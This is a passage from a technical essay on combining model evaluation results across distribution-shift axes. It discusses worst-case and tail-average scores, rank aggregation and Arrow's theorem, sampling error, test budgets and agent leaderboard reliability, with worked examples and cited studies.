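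max_α Σ_k α_k R_k(θ) = max_k R_k(θ)

A weighted mean of a model's losses is highest when all the weight is on the axis with the largest loss, and it then equals that loss. Scoring by the worst case is therefore the same as letting an adversary choose the weights separately for each model. The adversary puts all the weight on perturbation for A and on modality for C, whereas fixed weights are the same for both.

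Berriaud and Wattenhofer describe an earlier proposal that derives fixed weights from a game. One player picks a model, the other picks a test that is hard for it, and both may choose at random. Each test's weight is the probability that the second player picks it once neither player can gain by changing strategy. For these three models, modality would get 54% of the weight and perturbation 46%. A and C would tie at 0.262, and B would still come last with 0.28.

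B is the safest choice only if one model has to handle every case. By the same calculation, a laboratory that sent a random 46% of its cases to A and the rest to C would have an expected loss of at most 0.262 on every axis.

The worst case is a reasonable rule when one condition will dominate and nobody knows which. A hospital that will buy one make of scanner gains nothing from a model's good results on other makes. The rule also makes sense when the losses fall on different people, since patients at one hospital don't benefit from better diagnoses at another. If the cases will be an even mix of the four axes, choosing B over A raises the expected loss by about a quarter.

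A single bad test can also decide the result under the worst-case rule. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had AI agents fetch trade records from a simulated service that injects faults and duplicates, clean the records and submit them. They excluded one task because it required the agents to write out 750 rows, more than fits in a single submission. A task that every model fails equally lowers all the averages by the same amount without changing their order, but under the worst-case rule this one would have tied all the models.

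Noise causes a similar problem. If a model's true loss is 0.20 at each of ten hospitals and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the largest estimate will be about 0.25 on average. A model tested at more hospitals will tend to look worse for that reason alone.

One way to allow for hard tests is to subtract a reference. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness score as the largest increase in a model's risk, over a family of shifts, from its risk on the ordinary test data. Like the stability score for driving models, this score can favour a model that already predicts badly on the ordinary data. The paper also recommends reporting performance on the worst group, which would reveal this problem.

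Subtracting the lowest loss any model achieved on each axis avoids that weakness. The largest remaining gap, called the maximum regret, is 0.35 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.30 for C. An impossible test adds nothing to any model's regret. But regret depends on which models are compared, so adding a new model can change the ranking of the existing ones.

### Quantiles and tail averages

With many environments, a developer can look at the bad results without relying on the single worst one. A quantile rule uses the loss that a chosen share of environments does not exceed. A tail average, also called conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, is the mean of the losses beyond such a point. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) defines it as:

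CVaR_p = E[ ℓ | ℓ ≥ Q_p ]

Here Q_p is the p-quantile of the losses, so CVaR_0.9 is the expected loss on the hardest 10% of tasks. The definition works best when losses vary continuously. With only a few environments, several may tie at the quantile, and it is simpler to average a fixed number of the worst. Notation also varies. Zhang and colleagues write CVaR@0.2 for the average of the worst 20%, which is CVaR_0.8 in our notation.

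Suppose two models have these invented losses at ten hospitals:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 0.10 at eight hospitals, then 0.20 and 0.90 | 0.20 at seven hospitals, then 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 90% quantile | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average of the two worst | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Worst | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The quantile favours X because it would be the same whether X's loss at the tenth hospital were 0.25 or 0.90. The tail average includes that loss, so it favours Y.

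A tail average is also a weighted mean in which an adversary chooses the weights, but with a limit on each weight. Averaging the two worst of ten hospitals is equivalent to letting the adversary give each hospital at most half of the weight. With a limit of one tenth, the result is the ordinary mean, and with no limit it is the worst case. For the models on four axes, B wins if the adversary can put more than about 37% of the weight on one axis, and A wins otherwise. The limit may be easier to discuss than the weights, because it only requires a view on how uneven the real mix of cases could be.

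Zhang and colleagues report several of these measures for the same runs. Each model attempted five tasks with ten random seeds. The score, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of true records the model submitted with the share of its submitted records that were correct. The runs differ in task and seed rather than in data source, but the measures work the same way.

| | GPT-5 | Claude-Haiku-4.5 |
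|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.930 | 0.924 |
| Average of the worst 20% of runs | 0.720 | 0.799 |
| Worst run | 0.00 | 0.787 |
| Runs that clear 0.9 | 72% | 60% |

The means are almost equal, but the smaller model's tail average is clearly higher. However, the worst 20% is only ten runs, so a single run could account for the whole difference. If one of GPT-5's ten scored zero, the other nine averaged 0.80, about the same as Claude-Haiku-4.5's tail average.

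A very low score isn't always an accident, however. GPT-4o also had runs with a score of zero, and Zhang and colleagues repeated one of its tasks 30 times to find out why. The model kept requesting page 0, an off-by-one error, and solved the task in exactly the 14 runs where it varied that request. A bad worst-case score is therefore a reason to look at the individual runs before deciding how much weight to give it.

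### Minimum requirements

Developers can also set a limit for each axis and reject any model that exceeds one. The limits can stay in the original units, so nobody has to decide how many minutes of error equal one missed warning. The food-delivery company might require that the average error in January be at most 8 minutes and that at most 20% of late orders in the second city go without a warning. Of its two original models, A fails because it misses 22% of late orders in the second city, and B passes.

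More than one model may pass such limits, so developers usually need another rule to choose among them. With a limit of 0.25 on the four axes, no model passes, and with 0.30 only model B does. With 0.42, both B and C pass, and C has the lower loss with equal weights. Because the limit affects which models pass, developers should base it on what the application can tolerate and set it before seeing the results.

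Even if a limit of 0.3 is well founded, a loss of 0.299 passes and one of 0.301 fails. The risk of rejecting a good model also grows with the number of tests. If a good model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time.

The share of runs that clear a threshold is a different measure, because successes on some runs can offset failures on others. The result also depends on the threshold. GPT-5 clears 0.9 more often than Claude-Haiku-4.5, but at 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues also use, Claude-Haiku-4.5 clears the threshold on every run and GPT-5 does not.

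### Ranks instead of losses

If the losses have no sensible common scale, a developer can rank the models on each test and combine the ranks. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning* (2026), a benchmark for vision models, does this because its metrics have different units and ranges. It averages each model's ranks over the metrics for a task, and then over the tasks. Three other rules are common:

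- Borda count: with n models, first place on a test earns n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and last place none. The model with the most points wins.
- Mean win rate: this is the share of the other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over all tests. Without ties it gives the same order as the Borda count, because each model beaten is worth one point.
- Pairwise majority: one model ranks above another if it does better on more of the tests.

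All three discard the size of the differences. Model A has the lowest loss on three of the four axes, so it wins under each of these rules. It would still win if its loss on perturbation were 4.5 instead of 0.45. With the same losses throughout, each of the three models wins under at least one rule:

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, equal weights | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.2625 | A |
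| Worst axis | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.40 | B |
| Average of the two worst axes | 0.325 | 0.28 | 0.35 | B |
| Limit of 0.42 on each axis, then mean loss | Fails | 0.280 | 0.2625 | C |
| Borda points | 6 | 3 | 3 | A |

Another weakness of mean win rate is that adding a third model can change the order of the other two. Suppose models P and Q take five tests, and a developer then adds model R.

| | Without R | With R |
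|---|---|---|
| Order on three tests | P, Q | P, Q, R |
| Order on two tests | Q, P | Q, R, P |
| Mean win rate of P | 60% | 60% |
| Mean win rate of Q | 40% | 70% |

Adding R moves the lead from P to Q, although the results of P and Q don't change. R helps Q because Q beats R on all five tests, while P beats it on only three.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in results from HELM, a large suite of tests for language models. They ranked 15 models on world history questions by accuracy, speed and output length, and averaged the ranks. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude-3-Opus, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude-3-Opus. They found such flips in 44 of 57 subjects.

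Pairwise majority avoids this, because the comparison between two models uses only their own results. But it may not produce a ranking at all. These are Gordienko and colleagues' figures for formal logic:

| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to one of the others on two of the three metrics, so none beats both of the others.

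### Arrow's theorem

These problems are not due to a poor choice of rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three models and two tests, no rule for combining the tests' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete ranking without cycles, whatever the rankings on the individual tests.
- If every test ranks P above Q, the overall ranking does too.
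- The overall order of P and Q depends only on how each test orders those two.
- No single test always determines the overall order.

Anyone who combines rankings therefore has to give up at least one condition. Mean win rate violates the third, pairwise majority violates the first, and using only one test violates the last. More or better models would not help. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) proves a version of the theorem that holds even with infinitely many alternatives.

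Despite the theorem, many sets of results cause no trouble. Gordienko and colleagues tried many combinations of models and metrics on the HELM data, and pairwise majority gave a ranking without cycles in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. With three accuracy metrics, the ranking almost always had no cycles. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the share without cycles fell to 81%. Cycles become more likely when the metrics measure different things, as tests for different kinds of shift are meant to.

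They also prove that certain patterns rule out cycles. In one such pattern, the models can be ordered, for instance by size, so that each metric has one best point and the results get worse in both directions from it. With an odd number of metrics, pairwise majority then always gives a ranking. If a cycle occurs, they suggest looking for a model that beats all the others and, if there is none, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In a collection of 80 datasets, 40 had a full ranking, another 21 had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shorter list of candidates.

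The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not apply to rules that use comparable numerical losses. In a weighted mean, each model's total depends only on its own losses, so a third model cannot change the order of two others, and the ordering cannot contain a cycle. The size of the differences also matters, so A can beat C on three axes and still be worse overall.

The escape works only if the losses are comparable, and min–max scaling makes the result depend on other models again. The worst-case rule needs less comparability than a weighted mean, because the developer only has to say which of two losses on different axes is worse. Squaring every loss would therefore leave the worst-case ranking unchanged, but it would move B ahead of C under a mean with equal weights.

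### Diversity against stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) asked how unstable real rankings are. They measured a benchmark's diversity by how much the order of the models differs between its tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that look random. They then searched for changes that should not affect the overall ranking but would alter it as much as possible.

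For seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but, in expectation, does not change their order. For eleven benchmarks that use mean win rate, they started with the top fifth of the models and added others from the rest.

More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use mean win rate. GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the search could reverse 11% of pairs. OpenLLM, which covers subjects from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search could reverse 54%.

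When scores are averaged, randomising half of a task's answers has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight, because it halves every difference between models on that task. The search therefore amounts to finding the weights that most disrupt the ranking. Whether such a change is irrelevant depends on whether there was a good reason for the original weights. Even with changes in weight limited to a factor of two, the search could reverse the order of 13% of OpenLLM's model pairs.

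Because of the trade-off, a very stable ranking is not necessarily a good sign in tests under distribution shift. A developer could make a ranking more stable by choosing axes on which the models fail in similar ways, but the evaluation would then show less about how the models differ.

### Training for first place

The choice of rule also affects how easily a developer can reach the top of a leaderboard by training on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated, for each model on a leaderboard, the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first. The calculation assumed that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else. The table shows the medians across models.

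| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a model can gain a lot by improving on a few tasks where it did badly. Raising its score from 0.2 to 1 on one task makes up for being 0.1 behind on eight others. Under mean win rate, a model gains only the places it climbs on each task, so it must do well on nearly all of them to overtake a leader that ranks high throughout. Under pairwise majority, first place on half of the tasks guarantees at least a tie with every rival, which is why the median for BIG-Bench Hard can't exceed 12.

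These medians describe typical models, but developers whose models rank near the top have more reason to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on at most five tasks would put 0.98% of models first under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. By that measure, mean win rate is no longer the hardest rule to exploit, though the uncertainty ranges for mean win rate and pairwise majority overlap.

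The worst-case rule can be especially easy to exploit when the lower-ranked model has only one weak axis. Model A's losses are already 0.20 or less on every axis except perturbation, so it would overtake B if its developer trained it on the perturbation test until its loss there fell below 0.28.

A rule's resistance to such training has to be weighed against its other weaknesses. According to Gordienko and colleagues, HELM's developers originally chose mean win rate because their tests used different metrics. For HELM Capabilities in 2025, the developers switched to the mean score because win rates depended on which other models were included and were very sensitive to small differences in scores.

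## Sampling error in the aggregate and in the ranking

Every score comes from a limited sample, so small differences between models are unreliable under any rule for combining scores. With other patients from other hospitals, the aggregate risk would be slightly different, and two close models might swap places. This sampling error remains even when everyone agrees on the weights.

### The variance of the aggregate risk

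Suppose a developer tests a model on axis k in m_k environments, with n_k cases in each. The loss on a single case has three parts:

Loss = R_k + u + v

R_k is the model's average risk over all environments of that kind. The term u is the gap between this environment's risk and that average, and v is the gap between this case's loss and its environment's risk. The standard deviation of u is τ_k, the spread between environments, and that of v is σ_k, the spread within them.

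Averaging n_k cases divides the variance of v by n_k, so the average loss in one environment has variance τ_k² + σ_k²/n_k. Averaging m_k independent environments divides that by m_k. The weight α_k multiplies the variance by α_k², and the variances of independent axes add up:

Var(R̂) = Σ_k α_k² ( τ_k²/m_k + σ_k²/(m_k n_k) )

The standard error of the estimated aggregate risk R̂ is the square root of its variance. If two axes j and k use the same hospitals, their errors are correlated, and the sum for the variance must include the further term 2α_jα_k Cov(R̂_j, R̂_k).

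The table shows what an axis with a weight of 0.25, τ = 0.06 and σ = 0.4 contributes to the standard error of the aggregate. The two terms combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Test data | Hospital term | Patient term | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hospitals, 1,000 patients each | 0.0087 | 0.0018 | 0.0089 |
| 3 hospitals, 10,000 patients each | 0.0087 | 0.0006 | 0.0087 |
| 6 hospitals, 500 patients each | 0.0061 | 0.0018 | 0.0064 |

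Sampling ten times as many patients from the same three hospitals lowers the standard error by only 2%, while spreading the original 3,000 patients over six hospitals lowers it by 28%. The 3,000 patients from three hospitals estimate the average risk about as precisely as 130 patients from 130 different hospitals would. People who plan medical trials know this limit well. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* notes that larger clusters add little precision when the number of clusters is fixed.

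A developer who treats all cases as independent will therefore report too small a standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for language models with and without correcting for dependence between cases. The corrected error was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The copied predictions in the gene experiments inflated significance in a similar way.

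### A sample or a fixed list

The standard error should include the hospital term if the three tested hospitals are a sample of the hospitals where the model will be used. If the model will be used only in those three, they are a fixed list, so the term drops out and the axis contributes 0.0018. The axes themselves are normally a fixed list, since the developer chose them and gave each a weight.

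A hospital deciding whether to buy the model needs to estimate its own risk, which is harder than estimating the average because its risk may differ from that average. Before weighting, the standard error is 0.035 for the average hospital and √(τ² + τ²/m + σ²/(mn)), or 0.070, for one new hospital. *Causally-Interpretable Random-Effects Meta-Analysis* (2023) makes the same point about medical trials, where resampling the observed trials misses the extra variability of a new one.

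Variation between settings can make an interval much wider than it would be based on the number of patients alone. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, the model predicted 1.02 times the actual number of cases, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.32. Based on the number of patients alone, the interval would have been roughly 0.98 to 1.06. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* strongly encourages researchers to assess how much performance varies between settings.

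Cases can also be a fixed list, as in a driving test with published questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which arises because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Only prediction noise counts for the driving test. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a broader ability, so data noise counts as well.

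No formula can repair an unrepresentative sample. If only large teaching hospitals agreed to share data, τ describes the spread among large teaching hospitals.

### Comparing models on the same cases

Two models can each have a wide error bar while the difference between them is quite certain. These are invented losses at three hospitals:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Mean | Standard error |
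|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| Model B | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.038 |
| B − A | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.006 |

Both models were tested at the same three hospitals. Hospital 3 is hard for both, and subtracting one model's loss from the other's at each hospital removes that shared difficulty. The 95% interval for the paired difference of 0.03 runs from 0.005 to 0.055, which excludes zero. This interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, because three values give only a rough estimate of the spread. If the models had been tested at different hospitals, the difference would have a standard error of 0.051 and could not be distinguished from zero.

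The variance formula still applies to such comparisons if τ and σ describe the spread of the differences. In Wang's example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical language models must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing, and 8 if it uses the pairing. Also averaging repeated answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

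Pairing also reduces the number of cases a developer needs. Detecting a true difference δ in 80% of tests at the usual 5% level requires about 7.85 · Var(d)/δ² independent cases, where d is the difference between the two models' scores on one case. Miller applies this formula to two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and gets 969 questions for δ = 0.03. That calculation uses 1/9 for Var(d), but the correct value in this example is 1/12, so 727 questions are enough.

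When the aggregate is too complicated for a formula, developers can use a bootstrap over environments:

1. Within each axis, draw as many environments as there are, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep the results of all models for each drawn environment together.
3. Recompute every aggregate risk and the differences between models.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and use the spread of the differences as their uncertainty.

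*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a paired bootstrap over sites to compare two ways of calibrating predictions of death in intensive care. The intervals excluded zero in five of six comparisons, but three of those five rest on only six care units in a single hospital. A bootstrap is unreliable with so few units. With three hospitals, it can draw only ten different sets, and the standard error is about 18% too small on average.

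Neither method covers the variation between training runs, so a comparison of two designs still needs several trained copies of each.

### Reporting a range of ranks

Comparing six models involves 15 pairs, and some differences will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs of these models at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%.

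*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) explains how to turn corrected comparisons into a range of ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

Mandujano Reyes also compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. Five pairs of models differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. The ranges below assume that those three pairs have the largest gaps.

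| Model | Accuracy | Rank by score | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% | 1 | 1–4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% | 2 | 1–5 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% | 3 | 1–6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% | 4 | 1–6 |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% | 5 | 2–6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% | 6 | 3–6 |

Four of the six models could be the best, so a leaderboard that ranks them all from 1 to 6 would imply far more certainty than these data support.

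These ranges are simultaneous, meaning that they are all correct together with at least 95% confidence. The software package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) also covers marginal ranges, which have that confidence for a single model. A marginal range is enough for a developer who cares about one model named in advance, but anyone who picks a model after reading the whole table needs the simultaneous ranges. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) points out that the models whose ranges include rank 1 form a confidence set for the best model.

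### Why the worst result looks too bad

The worst-case rule tends to overstate a model's largest loss because taking the maximum favours estimates that chance has made too high, as in the earlier example with ten equally good hospitals. For the same reason, the lowest estimated aggregate risk among many models tends to be too low.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the gap between the best and worst group has the same upward bias, as do several other measures of how unevenly a model performs. A bootstrap does not remove it, because resampling adds more noise to estimates that are already noisy. For the variance between groups, they give the size of the bias exactly:

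Expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

With τ = 0.06, σ = 0.4 and 25 patients per hospital, the sampling variance is 0.16/25 = 0.0064. The expected observed variance is 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01, so the spread across hospitals appears to be 0.10 instead of 0.06. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance recovers the true variance on average. When Lum and colleagues corrected for this bias and for bootstrap noise in income data, apparent differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

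The standard error of an axis's mean needs no such correction, because the observed variance divided by m already estimates both terms of the formula. The corrected τ helps predict results at a new hospital and plan tests.

To estimate the worst-case loss, a developer can split each hospital's patients in two, then use one half to find the worst hospital and the other to measure its loss. This removes the upward bias. The developer may pick the wrong hospital from the first half, though, so the estimate tends to be slightly below the true worst-case loss.

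### Dividing a test budget

Suppose the environments are fixed and a developer can afford B test cases in total. If axis k gets N_k of them, the variance is Σ a_k/N_k with a_k = α_k²σ_k². At the best division, one more case must reduce the variance by the same amount on every axis, so a_k/N_k² must be equal for all of them. It follows that:

N_k = B · α_kσ_k / Σ_j α_jσ_j

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it this way. For example, if 4,000 cases are available, four equally weighted axes with spreads of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 get 500, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 cases. An equal division would need 5,500 cases for the same precision.

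The spreads must be estimated, and an estimate from a small pilot can be misleading. If a model errs on 5% of cases, a pilot of ten cases has a 60% chance of containing no errors. The estimated spread is then zero, and the axis gets no further cases. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) reports that Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than its baseline, while allocation in proportion to size was more reliable but never brought the largest gains. *TS-Neyman* (2026) keeps testing axes whose spread is still uncertain. A simpler precaution is to guarantee every axis a minimum number of cases.

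When the environments are a sample, the developer must also decide how many to recruit. If adding a hospital costs C and labelling a patient's data costs c, the best number of patients per hospital is:

n = (σ/τ) · √(C/c)

Suppose adding a hospital costs as much as labelling 400 patients. With the values from the hospital example, the optimal number of patients per hospital, n, is about 133. Three hospitals with 1,000 patients each cost as much as 4,200 labels. The same money pays for eight hospitals with 125 patients each, which lowers the axis's contribution to the standard error from 0.0089 to 0.0062 with a third of the patients. If each axis uses its optimal n, its share of the budget should be proportional to α_k(τ_k√C_k + σ_k√c_k).

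If the aim is to choose between two models, the spread in each of these formulas should be the spread of the paired differences, meaning the differences between the two models' losses on the same case. An axis on which the two models have equal losses on every case then needs few cases, even if its weight is large.

### When more tasks do not help

In October 2026, a study of AI agents applied this reasoning to leaderboards. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations are missing. (A model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models.)

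They fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in success between its sources. These are the estimated shares, grouped by their effect on a ranking of models:

| Source of variation | Share | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations | 72% | None, if all models face the same conditions |
| Lasting differences between models | 3% | What the ranking should show |
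| Models suited to particular benchmarks or scaffolds | 4% | Error that more tasks cannot reduce |
| Models suited to particular tasks, and unexplained variation | 21% | Error that more tasks reduce |

Reliability is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences. For a single benchmark, with n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds, it is:

Reliability = V_M / ( V_M + V_MT/n_t + V_MS/n_s + V_E/(n_t n_s) )

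V_M is the variance between models, V_MT is the variance from models being better suited to some tasks than others, V_MS is the same for scaffolds, and V_E is the unexplained variance. Scaffolds correspond to hospitals here, and tasks to patients. Adding tasks does not reduce V_MS/n_s, where n_s is the number of scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for models | With unlimited tasks | Reliability for model–scaffold pairs |
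|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results) | 45 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability for models would rise by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. The values in the last column are high because the ranking there is of models together with their scaffolds. A company buying a finished agent can therefore trust these rankings much more than a company that wants to put the model in its own scaffold.

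Adding benchmarks can improve reliability even when adding tasks does not. For the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. The shares in the table explain most of this difference. With one benchmark and one scaffold, reliability is about 3.2/(3.2 + 3.9), or 0.45, even with unlimited tasks. Using nine benchmarks shrinks most of the 3.9 and raises reliability to 0.74. By the same arithmetic, also testing every model with three scaffolds would raise it to about 0.87.

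The full set of tests cost over $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that using about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144, a saving of 83%, but with a reliability of 0.71. Achieving a reliability comparable to that of the full set costs about $19,000, a saving of 60%.

The scaffold estimates are the weakest part of the study. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark each. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between the rankings from two scaffolds is 0.15 on a scale up to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The limit on how much adding tasks can improve the ranking is therefore uncertain. It also depends on which models are compared, since V_M is small when they are all about equally good. Even after pooling all nine benchmarks, the ranges of ranks remain wide, and for many models next to each other in the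 ranking, the probability that one is better than the other is close to one half.

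## Language models and AI agents

Hu and Chen proposed their four axes for models of cells, but language models and the agents built on them face similar shifts. For example, a model that works well in one scaffold may work badly in another.

### Translating the four axes

| Axis | Models of cells | Language models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | Kind of measurement | Text, images or audio |
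| Scale | Molecules, cells or tissues | Length of the input or duration of the task |
| Context | Sites, protocols and populations | Languages, users or software environments |
| Perturbation | New drugs, doses and genes | Rewording, failed tools or hostile input |

Of the kinds of distribution shift, a change in context is the most similar for language models and other models. Testing a mostly English-language assistant on customers who write in Swahili is much like testing a diagnostic model at a new hospital.

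The analogy between biological scale and task length is looser. A tissue differs in kind from a cell, but a 100-step task may just be 100 short tasks in a row. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish only about 37% of such tasks, even if the last step is no harder than the first. A success rate that falls with length is therefore weak evidence that long tasks differ in kind from the ones in training. Evaluators should first calculate how far the rate would fall because of the number of steps alone.

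The correct response to a perturbation depends on the kind of perturbation and the model's purpose. A virtual cell has to predict the change that a drug causes, whereas a language model should usually give the same answer when a question is reworded. A model that simulates survey respondents should instead change its answers as much as people do. *ANES 2024*, an American election survey, asks people how much attention they pay to politics. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the options lowered the share of people choosing one of them by 4.4 percentage points. The same reversal lowered the share by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and did not change it for a model called Scout. Scout is the better choice for stable answers, but both models are wrong as simulations of respondents, Scout by 4.4 points and Mistral by 6.2.

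The biggest problem is that the companies behind leading language models often don't disclose their training data. Outside evaluators then can't calculate the overlap between training and test cases, so they can only assume that P_k is unfamiliar to the model. Writing new questions and keeping them private prevents a model from memorising them, but the training data may still contain thousands of similar ones. Agents can also come across answers during the test. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, found cases of this "solution contamination" in its own agent tests.

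### One correct answer or sixteen

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) scores the same answers in several ways, so it is a good test of how much the readout matters. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. At least three of four people solved the original question in every family.

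Each model answered every question six times. From the number of correct answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that one try would succeed, that at least one of four would, and that all four would:

| Correct answers out of six | One try | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The strictest score multiplies the last figure across the four questions in a family, which gives the probability that all sixteen answers are right. In the aggregate risk, the whole family is a single case, and φ maps its sixteen answers to 1 if they are all correct and 0 otherwise.

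These are the results in per cent for the first six of 18 models:

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 97.8 | 79.1 |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% when all sixteen answers had to be right. Of the 153 pairs among the 18 models, only two pairs changed order (fifth with sixth, and seventh with eighth), and both differences are within the margin of error. The stricter readout mainly widened the gaps between models. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all sixteen.

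GPT-6.2 Sol scores highest when one success in four tries is enough, though its lead is also within the margin of error. GPT-6.2 Astra's three scores on individual questions are almost equal (97.5% for all four tries), so it tends to get a question right either always or never. If its failures were random, a 97.8% chance of success on each try would give only a 70% chance of success on all sixteen. Sol's failures are more scattered, so retrying helps it more. Retrying is useful for code that a program can check, but not when a customer sees only the first answer.

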